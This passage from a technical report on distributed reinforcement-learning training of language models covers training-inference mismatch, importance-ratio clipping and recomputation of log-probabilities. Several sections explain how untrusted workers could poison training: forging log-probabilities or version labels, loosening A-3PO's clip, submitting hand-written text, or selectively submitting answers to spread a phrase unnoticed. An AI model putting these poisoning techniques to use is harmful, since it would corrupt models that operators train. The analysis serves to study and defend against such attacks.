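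The grouping depends on the kernels (low-level GPU routines), the batch size, and the number of GPUs each matrix is split across. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran the same competition problems through an 8-billion-parameter model under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Even with a fixed random seed, the model gave 12 different answers per problem on average.

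Mixture-of-experts models are worse. A router in each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny rounding difference can switch it to a different sub-network. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two engines chose different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers for the average token. They measured the resulting error as a shift in log-odds. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for the sampled token and $q$ the generating engine's, then

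$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The typical size of $\varepsilon$ barely depends on how likely the token is, but its effect on the ratio does. A shift of 1 gives a ratio of 2.55 when $p$ is 0.1 and only 1.02 when $p$ is 0.99. This explains why Miahi's largest ratios came from rare tokens. Yu and colleagues compared about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model with about 12 million from a dense model, which has no router:

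| Size of the log-odds shift | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |

For a token with probability 0.1, an upward shift at the 99th percentile gives a ratio of 1.36 in the dense model and 2.68 in the other model.

Some honest errors always go in the same direction. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, as a cause of mismatch. With top-p set to 0.9, an engine that logs the unadjusted probabilities can under-report the probability of each sampled token by up to 10%, but never over-reports it.

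### Training against an exact reference

Measuring the effect of mismatch requires a comparison run without it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a generation engine that makes such a run possible. VeXact shares its model code and kernels with the training software, and the kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

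The first test used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so PPO clipping could not affect the result. It trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on math problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534.

The second test used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model and compared both sources of the ratio's denominator. With VeXact, where the two sources agree, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities of the text vLLM generated, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the trainer used the probabilities vLLM reported, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in repeats with other random seeds, another dataset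 and a Llama model.

The VeXact study gives a different explanation for each failure. The recomputed denominator was not the probability with which the token had been sampled, and the error shifted the loss for failures more than for successes. The usual estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed close to the reference for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling, so an operator watching only those estimates would have missed the problem.

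The reported denominator, by contrast, was correct. The proposed explanation for the decline is that the trainer improves the model as computed by its own numerics, and some of that improvement does not carry over to the engine that generates the text. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. Ten steps are too few to prove that this caused the later decline. Still, the run with reported values shows that training can fail even when every worker reports correct log-probabilities.

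Limits on the ratio repaired most of the damage. The best configurations did two things:

- They multiplied the recomputed ratio by $p_{\text{old}}/q$, capped at 2, which puts the engine's probability back into the denominator.
- They rejected whole answers in which the recomputed and reported values had drifted too far apart.

Together, these steps tracked the VeXact run closely. Rejecting answers based on the gap between the *current* policy and the reported values worked less well, because that gap also includes normal changes in the policy. Both steps rely on the engine's reported values being correct.

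Zhang, Ding and colleagues removed the mismatch while keeping vLLM. Their kernels add numbers in a fixed binary tree, within each GPU and across GPUs, so the result does not depend on how many GPUs share the work. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy reached 0.73 with the tree kernels, 0.68 with kernels that fix the order only across batch sizes, and 0.60 with ordinary BF16. Generation took 22% to 63% longer with the tree kernels. Such kernels remove unintentional error from the log-probabilities a worker reports, but they don't stop the worker from sending a different number from the one it computed.

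### A small error that stopped learning

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of a wrong ratio. The reward was minus the length of the answer, so the 0.6-billion-parameter model only had to learn to stop at once. When the trainer and vLLM used the same precision, the average answer shrank from 109 tokens to 20 in 100 steps. When the trainer used 32-bit precision and vLLM used BF16, the average only fell from 101 to 96.

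The mean absolute error in the log-ratio was 0.076, or about 8% of the ratio. It came from the numerator, but a report that was wrong by the same factor would have produced the same ratio. Hugging Face then changed one thing at a time:

| Ratio | Clip range $\varepsilon$ | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the error | 0.2 | No |
| Error removed with a second, BF16 pass | 0.2 | Yes |
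| Fixed at 1 | None in effect | Yes |
| Contains the error | 10 | Yes |

A wrong ratio can do harm through the weights or through the clip. In the last row, the false weights remained in the update, and the model still learned about as well as with matching precision, so the damage came from the clip. A token whose log-ratio was wrong by 0.25 had a ratio of 1.28, so PPO treated it as if it had already moved far enough and gave it no gradient. At step 5, this happened to 17.2% of tokens, while only 0.4% had really moved past the bound. A learning rate ten times higher overcame the failure.

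Removing the clip does not always help. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated the same two roles by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used GRPO with two updates per batch. Setting every weight to 1 while keeping the clip made almost no difference, but removing the clip made training unstable. This is compatible with Hugging Face's result because the clip there responded mostly to rounding error, while in the Countdown runs it responded to real changes in the policy.

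The weight was dispensable only because the text was fresh. Li and colleagues also used Countdown, but in their stale runs the sampler kept its original parameters for all 40 training steps. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model started at 8.2% accuracy and reached 46.5% with fresh text. With stale text, it ended at 20.9% when the trainer used a truncated ratio and at 0.2% when it used no ratio. False log-probabilities can therefore do the most harm in very asynchronous runs, because they spoil a correction that training needs there.

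### Weights that the trainer altered on purpose

Yu and colleagues ran ablations that resemble forgery more than rounding does, although they had a different purpose. They trained a mixture-of-experts model on GSM8K with different rules for turning the two engines' probabilities into a weight, and averaged accuracy over five math benchmarks and three seeds.

| Weight given to each token | Average accuracy |
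|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 28.9% |
| Always 1 | 31.0% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% |
| Their method, with a cap that tightens for likely tokens | 34.8% |
| The same, with very small ratios also raised | 6.0% |
| Ratio capped at 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Ratio capped at 1 | 8.8% |

Each altered rule is equivalent to a pattern of false reports. Capping the ratio at 1.13 has the same effect as a worker over-reporting the log-probability of every token whose true ratio is higher, by just enough to lower the ratio to 1.13. The cap changed only 4.3% of the tokens, but the model's performance fell far below its starting level, though the result varied widely between seeds.

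Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed cap removing weight mainly from unlikely tokens. This does not obviously explain why the run with every weight set to 1 did so much better, since that run ignored the mismatch on all tokens. Still, a selectively wrong ratio did far more damage in these experiments than no ratio. The trainer applied these rules to the entire batch, whereas a worker that forges log-probabilities controls only its own part.

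### Where the studies disagree

Papers disagree about whether the numerical error grows during training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems and saw the mismatch rise at about the same time as validation accuracy collapsed, around step 300. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed both the rise and the collapse. They conclude that the mismatch results from the optimization and is not a fixed property of the software. Li and colleagues, however, found that the numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant while the part due to staleness grew.

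The length of the runs may explain much of this. Li and colleagues stopped at 40 steps so that no run would have collapsed, and the growth in *Beyond Precision* came much later. The measures also differ. *Beyond Precision* sums its indicator over all tokens in an answer, so longer answers raise it even if the error per token stays the same, and the average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 by around step 100. But the error per token can also grow. Hugging Face saw its spread increase almost sixfold in 50 steps as the trainer's 32-bit weights drifted away from the rounded copies that vLLM used.

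The studies also disagree about remedies:

| Remedy | Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Precision* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Collapse near step 300 | 31.0% |
| Truncate token ratios at 2 | No collapse | 31.4% |
| Mask token ratios | Collapse, but later | 34.2% |
| Use FP16, a more precise 16-bit format | Collapse | 31.0% |

In *Beyond Precision*, truncation was the only ratio correction that prevented a collapse, and masking failed. Yu and colleagues found that truncation added almost nothing and that masking came second to their new method. FP16 helped in neither study, though it solved Hugging Face's problem. The models, run lengths and masks all differed, so no ranking of these remedies can be safely applied to forged log-probabilities.

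*Beyond Precision* proposes lowering the learning rate instead. Once answer length suddenly grows, the trainer halves the rate at regular intervals. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps the run took to reach that growth. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 steps only delayed it. This method doesn't use reported probabilities. It would also slow the harm from a forger, but it slows learning from honest data too and leaves the forger's share of each update unchanged.

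### From honest errors to forged ones

The evidence on thresholds applies best to forged log-probabilities, because clipping has the same effect on a wrong ratio whether rounding or forgery caused the error. A worker could therefore reproduce the gradient loss that Hugging Face reported on its own tokens, without using extreme values. The operator probably wouldn't get an early warning, because the policy-movement estimates in the VeXact study looked normal for a long time.

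Hugging Face's finding that false *weights* are tolerable is much weaker evidence. The correlation between error and advantage in that experiment was only 0.07 at step 50. A forger who matched errors of the same size to the advantage could push the correlation close to 1, which would make the covariance about 14 times as large. Some of that bias would only rescale the update for a prompt, as the earlier derivation showed, but some would shift training between prompts or between tokens. No mismatch experiment has tested errors matched to the advantage in this way. A forger can also introduce errors far larger than the largest honest errors on a dense model, up to the trainer's limit.

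The experiments probably overstate the danger in two other ways. First, rounding affects every rollout in the batch, whereas a forger affects only its own. Second, mismatch between the trainer and the engine can harm training even when the denominator is correct. This happened in the VeXact study's run with reported values, apparently because the trainer and engine were in effect slightly different models, a difference that forging a log-probability doesn't create. The size of those collapses is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a forger would do.

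### The missing experiment

A direct test could start from the VeXact study's 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO setup, which is stable without mismatch and fits on one eight-GPU machine. Simulated workers would report their log-probabilities, some of them falsified, and the trainer would use the reported values in the denominator of the importance ratio.

| Choice | Settings to compare |
|---|---|
| Age of the generating checkpoint | 0, 4 and 8 updates |
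| Share of rollouts from forging workers | 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% |
| Error pattern | The same shift for every token; random errors; the same random errors sorted by advantage; errors only on chosen words |
| Limiting rule | None; PPO clip; two-sided clip; truncation at 2; truncation at 5; mask from 0.5 to 5; GSPO |

The most important comparison is between random and sorted errors. Both runs would contain the same false values, but the sorted run would assign the lowest values to failed answers. Any difference in results would come from where the forger placed the errors, not from their size. If the results did not differ, the studies of honest errors would be a good guide to forgery.

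The 25% share matches *Hail to the Thief*, where one malicious participant in four was enough for one attack to reach a success rate of almost 100% in as few as 40 iterations. That result provides a baseline for judging whether false probabilities add anything to what a worker can already do with bad text. Two further baselines are necessary. A run without the forging workers' rollouts would separate the harm of forged probabilities from the loss of data, and a run with every ratio fixed at 1 would test whether a partly forged correction is worse than no correction.

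The main outcome would be accuracy on unseen problems, reported separately for easy and hard ones because the formulas predict that several forgeries shift training toward easy problems. The experimenters should also record answer length, the frequency of any targeted words, and the forging workers' share of the gradient. The clipped fraction and the effective sample size would show whether an operator could have noticed the forgery before the reward fell. The runs should be long, because the final collapse with recomputed values came after more than 1,600 steps.

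The table gives 112 combinations at each checkpoint age, not counting repeats with different seeds. A first stage could use less compute by taking saved batches, computing the gradient once with true log-probabilities and once with forged ones, and measuring the angle between the two. Hugging Face made a similar comparison for rounding error, and the clip's effect was clear by step 10, when the noise in the gradient already exceeded the signal. Full training runs could then focus on the forgeries that change the gradient's direction most, plus a few that look harmless, because a small bias repeated in every batch may not be visible in any single batch.

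## Does recomputing log-probabilities on trusted nodes close the gap?

A trainer can ignore the log-probabilities that workers report and compute its own from the submitted tokens. A false log-probability then can't affect the update unless the loss uses the reported value elsewhere. Whether the trainer still corrects for stale text depends on which weights it uses. In *start-of-step recomputation*, it uses its weights from just before it trains on the batch. In *checkpoint recomputation*, it loads the older weights that the worker used. Neither method shows that the worker sampled the text from the model.

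### INTELLECT-2's ratio starts at 1

INTELLECT-2 recomputed log-probabilities with the weights from the start of each round and used them for the denominator of every ratio in that round. As Jaghouar and colleagues describe it, each round had 4,096 rollouts (16 answers to each of 256 prompts), which the trainer split into eight batches of 512, with one optimizer step per batch. The workers had generated the rollouts with weights at least two rounds, or 16 optimizer steps, older than those used for the recomputation.

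| Optimizer step | Rollouts | Ratio | Updates the ratio covers | Updates since the worker's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | $p_{\theta_0}/p_{\theta_0}=1$ | 0 | 16 or more |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | $p_{\theta_1}/p_{\theta_0}$ | 1 | 17 or more |
| 5 | 2,049–2,560 | $p_{\theta_4}/p_{\theta_0}$ | 4 | 20 or more |
| 8 | 3,585–4,096 | $p_{\theta_7}/p_{\theta_0}$ | 7 | 23 or more |

On average, the ratio covered 3.5 updates out of at least 19.5.

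In the earlier three-token example, the worker's policy gave the correct token C a probability of 0.1, and the current policy gives it 0.4. The correct ratio is 4, but start-of-step recomputation makes it 1. The first update is therefore uncorrected and raises C's score by 0.09 instead of 0.24. Because the trainer ignores the probability the worker reports, a false report has no effect on the update, but an accurate one can't improve it either.

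This example exaggerates the loss for INTELLECT-2, which used a learning rate of only $3\times10^{-7}$ and a tight limit on the gradient. Most token probabilities probably changed much less than fourfold in 16 updates.

The extra forward pass takes little time. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) reports 4 to 8 seconds per training step for models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Replacing the pass with a nearly instant approximation shortened the whole run from 1.82 to 1.53 hours for the smaller model and from 16.10 to 14.54 hours for the larger one.

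### How much staleness training tolerates

The most direct evidence on start-of-step recomputation is a preliminary trial by Jaghouar and colleagues, in which training on text up to four steps old did no visible harm. But the trial used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a context of 2,048 tokens, while the main run used a model about twenty times larger and a context of 32,000 tokens. Model size matters because, in the same paper's stability tests, small models stayed stable while the gradients of both 32-billion-parameter models kept growing. Rewards rose in the main run, but there was no synchronous run of the same size to compare it with.

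Templar Research compared grail with an on-policy run in TRL, an open-source training library. Both trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math, and grail's rollouts were up to eight steps old. The learning curves were close throughout, and grail's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 3% to 41% in roughly 320 updates. Templar Research cautions that this was a single run, although five internal runs with the same settings ended at nearly the same level. grail also generated three to four times more rollouts than its trainer could use and kept the most informative groups, which may have hidden some of the harm from staleness. It is also unclear from grail's public descriptions where its denominator comes from, so the result may not apply to start-of-step recomputation.

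Much older text can still be useful. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained six models on text at least 256 updates old, comparing GRPO with their own method, M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization). The table gives average accuracy on math benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | GRPO, fresh text | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
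| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO averages $(\log\rho)^2$ over the tokens whose update would move the ratio $\rho$ further from 1. It drops the tokens with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. This removes far fewer tokens than GRPO's clip. On stale text, GRPO's clip mostly removes tokens where the model was uncertain, such as "First" and "Thus" at the start of a reasoning step.

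These results don't support INTELLECT-2's choice, because M2PO's ratio has the old policy in the denominator. With start-of-step recomputation, every $\log\rho$ would begin at zero, so M2PO would have nothing to drop, however old the text was. Like PPO's clip, M2PO also doesn't restrict failed tokens with ratios above 1, so if a worker supplied the denominator, a forged ratio of 20 on a failed token would keep its full weight.

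Other runs failed at much shorter lags. *Stale but Stable* tested a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model whose workers received new weights every eight training steps, with the generating engine's probability in the denominator. GRPO collapsed at step 429 and GSPO at step 424. Before the collapse, GRPO's best score on AIME 2024 was 30.2%, against 31.3% when workers got new weights at every step. A comparison that ended before the collapse would therefore have shown almost no harm, and grail's ended after about 320 updates.

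Leaving out the ratio had the clearest effect in the Countdown experiments by Li, Zhou and Lan, where a model trained on stale text without it ended with almost no correct answers. Recomputing log-probabilities at the start of a step therefore looks reasonable when the lag is only a few small updates. For longer lags, the trainer needs a denominator that reflects the older policy.

### Recomputing with the worker's checkpoint

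Checkpoint recomputation provides that denominator. In the three-token example, the trainer loads the weights that gave C a probability of 0.1, recomputes that probability, and gets the correct ratio of 4 regardless of what the worker reported.

*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple that ignores the log-probabilities its workers stored and recomputes them by running the finished text through a saved copy of the old policy. It does this for numerical accuracy, not to guard against dishonest workers. Some of the method's requirements are harder to meet when strangers own the workers.

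To recompute log-probabilities, the trainer has to keep the old weights. RLAX holds a limited number of versions in memory and deletes one only when every part of the system has moved past it. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept the last five checkpoints, about 310 GB in total, which would have covered its usual lag. Longer lags need much more space. In the M2PO experiments, a lag of 256 updates spanned 64 training steps, and 64 checkpoints of INTELLECT-2's size would take about 4 TB. Zheng and colleagues avoided storing the old weights by storing the generated text instead.

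The trainer also needs to know which checkpoint the worker used. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes a design in which the worker records a version number for each token next to the log-probability, so a worker that can forge the log-probability can also forge the version number. Suppose five stored checkpoints give a token probabilities of 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, the worker used the third, and the current policy gives it 0.40. The correct ratio is 2, but a false version number can change it to 4, 2.9, 1.4 or 1. The worker has much less freedom than if it could report any log-probability, but because each token has its own version number, it could still pick the most useful checkpoint every time. Requiring version numbers never to decrease within a rollout would remove most of that freedom.

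INTELLECT-2's workers checked the weights they downloaded against a published checksum. This protected honest workers from corrupted downloads but couldn't prove to the trainer which weights a dishonest worker had used. grail's hidden-state proofs are meant to establish which weights a worker used.

### What the extra pass costs

In *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of storing old weights and using them to recompute log-probabilities. They trained two models to act as agents, with the workers' weights at most three versions behind the trainer's.

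| | 4B dense model | 30B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| One stored version | 8.0 GB | 15.3 GB |
| Five stored versions | 40.2 GB | 76.4 GB |
| Loading an old version | 7.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Forward pass with old weights | 45.1 s | 147.2 s |
| Total time added per training step | 95.2 s | 178.2 s |
| Training steps measured | 77 | 11 |

The 15.3 GB is probably one machine's share, since 30 billion 16-bit weights take about 60 GB. Both runs ended when part of the software crashed. Guan and colleagues don't claim that the stored weights caused the crashes, but they point to the extra memory and computation. A shorter table in the paper gives lower figures for the extra time, 25 and 150 seconds.

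RLAX's recomputation added less than 10% to the total time, because the system spent most of its time generating text and the trainer had idle time. Guan and colleagues also tried giving the old policy its own hardware, so it could run while the trainer updated the current one. One split of the machines shortened the combined work by 6.8%, and another lengthened it by 7.2%.

Their third option doesn't require storing old weights. Just before each update, the system interrupts the workers, collects their unfinished text, and computes its log-probabilities with the current weights, which the update will overwrite. Generation stops in the meantime. This option would also partly check the version label, because text that arrives before a new version exists can't have come from that version, though it could have come from an older one.

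A network that checks its workers may already do some of the computation needed to recompute log-probabilities. INTELLECT-2's validators ran submitted text through the model to reconstruct the model's internal activations, and computing log-probabilities from the final activations takes only one more layer. But the validators checked only a random sample of submissions, and the trainer needs an importance-ratio denominator for every token it uses.

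### When one answer comes from several checkpoints

When workers load new weights in the middle of an answer, a single version label per rollout is wrong for some of its tokens.

If a worker writes 400 tokens with version 7 and the next 600 with version 8, the trainer has to run version 7 over the first 400 tokens. It then runs version 8 over all 1,000, because the later tokens depend on the earlier ones, and keeps only the last 600 log-probabilities. This takes 1,400 token evaluations instead of 1,000, plus the time to switch weights.

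Recomputing log-probabilities on trusted nodes can still give the wrong values. A worker normally stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid reprocessing it for each new token. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that keep these results after switching to new weights. The next token's probability then depends on both the old and new weights, so the trainer can't reproduce it by running either version alone. It would have to combine the old results with the new weights in the same way the worker did.

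RLAX avoids mixing weight versions within an answer by making its workers discard unfinished answers whenever they load new weights. This wastes more generated text as answers get longer. *MOLT* (2026), a training framework for agents, lets one answer mix several weight versions and keeps the log-probability recorded when each token was sampled. That is simpler and numerically better, but it relies on the worker's record.

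### The missing old logits

By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the trainer has often discarded the weights it would need to recompute the old logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Guan and colleagues call this the missing-old-logit problem and report that three widely used training libraries, verl, ROLL and slime, leave it unsolved.

The full ratio, $p_\theta/q$, is the numerical mismatch, $p_{\text{old}}/q$, times the staleness, $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$. Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the trainer's software computes from the worker's checkpoint. A trainer that has $p_{\text{old}}$ can apply a strict mask to the mismatch and PPO's clip to the staleness. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is missing, many systems substitute the probability from a later checkpoint that the trainer still has. The product stays the same, but the first factor then includes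 some of the staleness, and the second includes only the rest.

Suppose an engine gave a token a probability of 0.100, the trainer's software would give it 0.101 with the same weights, a later version gives it 0.140, and the current policy gives it 0.150.

| | Mismatch factor | Staleness factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct old version | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| Later version | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.5 |

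If the trainer used the later version, a mask that allows mismatches of up to 20% would drop this token, even though the two programs agree to within 1%. The clip would also miss most of the policy change. A forged $q$ would be harder to notice, because staleness already makes the mismatch factor differ from 1.

Guan and colleagues tested four choices for the middle policy. The table averages their success rates over five sets of customer-service and delivery tasks.

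| Middle policy | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| A later version | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Interpolation between the worker's and current probabilities | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Moving average of recent weights | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| Exact old version | 44.2% | 47.8% |

Exact recomputation was best on average, and the moving average came close with one extra copy of the model instead of five and no version label. But in these experiments the mismatch factor still included the engine's recorded probability $q$, so recovering $p_{\text{old}}$ doesn't protect a trainer that still uses $q$ in its loss. The trainer also replaces the moving average with the current weights whenever fewer than 90% of tokens pass the mask and the clip, so a worker that supplies enough tokens could trigger this replacement by misreporting their probabilities.

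### The numerical difference that remains

If the trainer divides by $p_{\text{old}}$ instead of $q$, the training-inference mismatch remains as an error in the ratio, even when the trainer has exactly the right weights. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), this error is small for each token but accumulates over long answers.

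Relative error is largest for rare tokens. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) models the difference between the two engines' probabilities as an error with mean zero and variance proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the token's probability. If the typical error is 1% of the probability at $q=0.5$, it is about 10% at $q=0.01$ and about 100% at $q=0.0001$.

This error can make training fail, as it did in the VeXact experiments with recomputed denominators, even though every worker was honest. The most effective repair put the engine's own value back into the ratio. An operator therefore has to choose between a reported value that may be exact but is unverified and a recomputed value that is trustworthy but slightly wrong.

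Zhou and colleagues reduced the error by making the trainer perform its calculations in nearly the same order as the workers. They measured the average gap in log-probability between the workers' policy and the trainer's at each of 512 steps. The 95th percentile was 0.044 without their recomputation method and 0.020 with it. (The measure includes ordinary changes in the policy, so rounding doesn't account for all of the remaining 0.020.)

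Workers owned by strangers are harder to match. According to *Stale but Stable*, the gap between trainer and worker can differ by orders of magnitude across GPU generations, even with the same model and code. For mixture-of-experts models, one remedy is to record which sub-networks the worker used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. This helped in the paper's tests, but on an open network the record would be another unverified report. A false record would change how the trainer's model processes the text, so it could distort the numerator of the ratio as well as the denominator.

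### A shortcut that brings the reported value back

A-3PO avoids the forward pass for the proximal policy, the recent model that anchors PPO's clip. Li and colleagues reason that this anchor only has to lie somewhere between the worker's policy and the current one. They therefore interpolate between two log-probabilities that the trainer already has:

$$\log p_{\text{prox}}=\alpha\log\hat q+(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta,\qquad \alpha=\frac1d,$$

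where $\hat q$ is the reported probability and $d$ is the staleness in training steps, with $\alpha=1$ if $d=0$. The calculation takes about a thousandth of a second. Final rewards were nearly the same as with the full pass, at 0.791 against 0.797 for the smaller model and 0.623 against 0.627 for the larger one. Li and colleagues have added the method to AReaL.

It also gives the reported value a second route into the update. With $\hat\rho=p_\theta/\hat q$, the two factors of the decoupled objective become

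$$\frac{p_{\text{prox}}}{\hat q}=\hat\rho^{\,1-\alpha},\qquad \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{prox}}}=\hat\rho^{\,\alpha}.$$

When the trainer computes the proximal policy itself, a false report affects only the first factor, which is outside the clip. With interpolation, it affects both factors, so a worker can also decide whether the clip removes a token. A trainer like INTELLECT-2's, which has no factor outside the clip, would be exposed to reported values for the first time if it switched to interpolation.

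Guan and colleagues prove that interpolation adds no independent reference. It only changes the bounds on $\hat\rho$. They confirmed this by removing the interpolation and applying the converted bounds directly, which gave an almost identical training curve. In A-3PO, the clip keeps a successful token if $\hat\rho^{1/d}\le1+\varepsilon$, which is the same as $\hat\rho\le(1+\varepsilon)^d$. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bounds widen quickly:

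| Staleness $d$ | Highest ratio for a successful token | Lowest ratio for a failed token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 0.03 |

The wider bounds suit honest workers, since older text should have larger ratios. But the code calculates $d$ from the version number attached to each token. If the worker supplies that number, it can report an older version than the one it used and get a looser limit. At a staleness of eight, it could give a successful token a weight of 4.3, compared with 1.2 under the standard clip. A separate cap on the outside factor would reduce this. Without such a cap, the weight of a failed token still has no upper limit.

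### A likely text is not necessarily a sampled one

Even a perfect recomputation measures only how likely the checkpoint was to produce the text, not whether it did. A person could write an answer by hand, and the trainer could still compute a log-probability for every token.

Suppose the worker's owner types a correct answer, "Plainly, the answer is 12". Ignoring the comma, the probabilities might be as follows. The last column gives the ratio that importance sampling would require if the owner was certain to write these words, making the true behavior probability of each word 1.

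| Token | Worker's checkpoint | Current policy | Recomputed ratio | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0.0004 | 0.00044 | 1.10 | 0.00044 |
| the | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| answer | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.09 |

Every recomputed ratio is close to 1 and would pass the usual clip of 0.2, so the trainer would reinforce the owner's wording at full strength. The ratios are close to 1 because they compare two versions of the same model, and text that is improbable under one is usually about as improbable under the other. For the whole answer, the recomputed ratio is about 1.26, while the correct one is about 0.000007. A much tighter upper bound, such as the 1.004 that Guan and colleagues used, would remove three of the answer's tokens, but it would also remove honestly sampled tokens with the same ratios. Start-of-step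 recomputation has the same problem, because its ratio is exactly 1 for any text at the first optimizer step and later reflects only how the trainer's own model has changed since then.

"Plainly" has a very low probability, but honest sampling also produces rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.0004 comes up about once in 2,500 draws. Telling honest sampling from dishonest sampling requires a statistical test over many tokens, which a ratio doesn't provide.

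The general effect resembles a forged number. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that the worker submits text $y$. With checkpoint recomputation and the exact ratio for whole texts, the expected update is

$$\sum_y w(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\,A(y)\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{w(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\,A(y)\nabla\log p_\theta(y).$$

If the worker samples honestly, the factor $w/p_{\text{old}}$ is 1. Otherwise, it distorts the weight of each text just as $e^{-f}$ does for a false report. Clipping can limit a forged ratio but not this factor, because the trainer has no access to $w$.

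A worker can also bias training just by choosing which of the model's answers to submit. Suppose the model solves half of its problems, and a certain phrase appears in 10% of its answers, whether or not they are correct. The worker generates answers honestly but submits only correct ones with the phrase and wrong ones without it. It keeps half of what it generates, so $w/p_{\text{old}}$ is 2 for the answers it submits and 0 for the rest. The checkpoint sampled every submitted token, and every recomputed log-probability is correct. But the phrase appears in all of the submitted successes and none of the submitted failures, so training will make it more common. The worker's success rate would fall from 50% to 10%, which an operator might notice, though a milder selection would be harder to detect.

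Recomputing log-probabilities on a trusted machine does not show that the model generated the text, because the machine can calculate them for text from any source. Templar Research ran into the same limit with hidden-state proofs, which show that the right model processed a text but not that it generated the text. Both of the early cheats against grail exploited that gap.

### Three separate answers

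| Source of the denominator | Can a false number enter the update? | Does the ratio correct for staleness? | Does it show that the worker sampled the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's report | Yes | Yes, if the report is true | No |
| Trainer's weights at the start of the step | No | No | No |
| Worker's checkpoint, run by the trainer | No, but a false version label can | Yes, apart from numerical differences | No |
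| Worker's report, with an interpolated proximal policy | Yes, and it also affects the clip | Yes, if the report is true | No |

Recomputing log-probabilities on trusted nodes fully protects against forged values if the trainer removes the reported values from every part of the loss, including masks, penalties and interpolated anchors.

For staleness, start-of-step recomputation adds little overhead and has worked for lags of a few steps. At longer lags, checkpoint recomputation is worth its overhead if the operator can verify the version label and the numerical differences stay small.

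Checking that the worker sampled honestly requires a separate test. The recomputed token probabilities can be used in a statistical test for this, but using them as denominators in the importance ratios doesn't protect against text that the model didn't write or that the worker selected from the model's outputs.

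## Can a validator detect a false log-probability?

A validator can detect a large false report by running the worker's checkpoint over the submitted text and comparing the resulting log-probabilities with the reported ones. It can't reliably detect a small one, because an honest worker's numbers also differ slightly from the validator's. Among the networks described earlier that accept text from strangers, only grail makes this comparison. The other checks test whether the right model processed the text, or whether the tokens look like samples from it. A worker could pass most of them while reporting a false log-probability.

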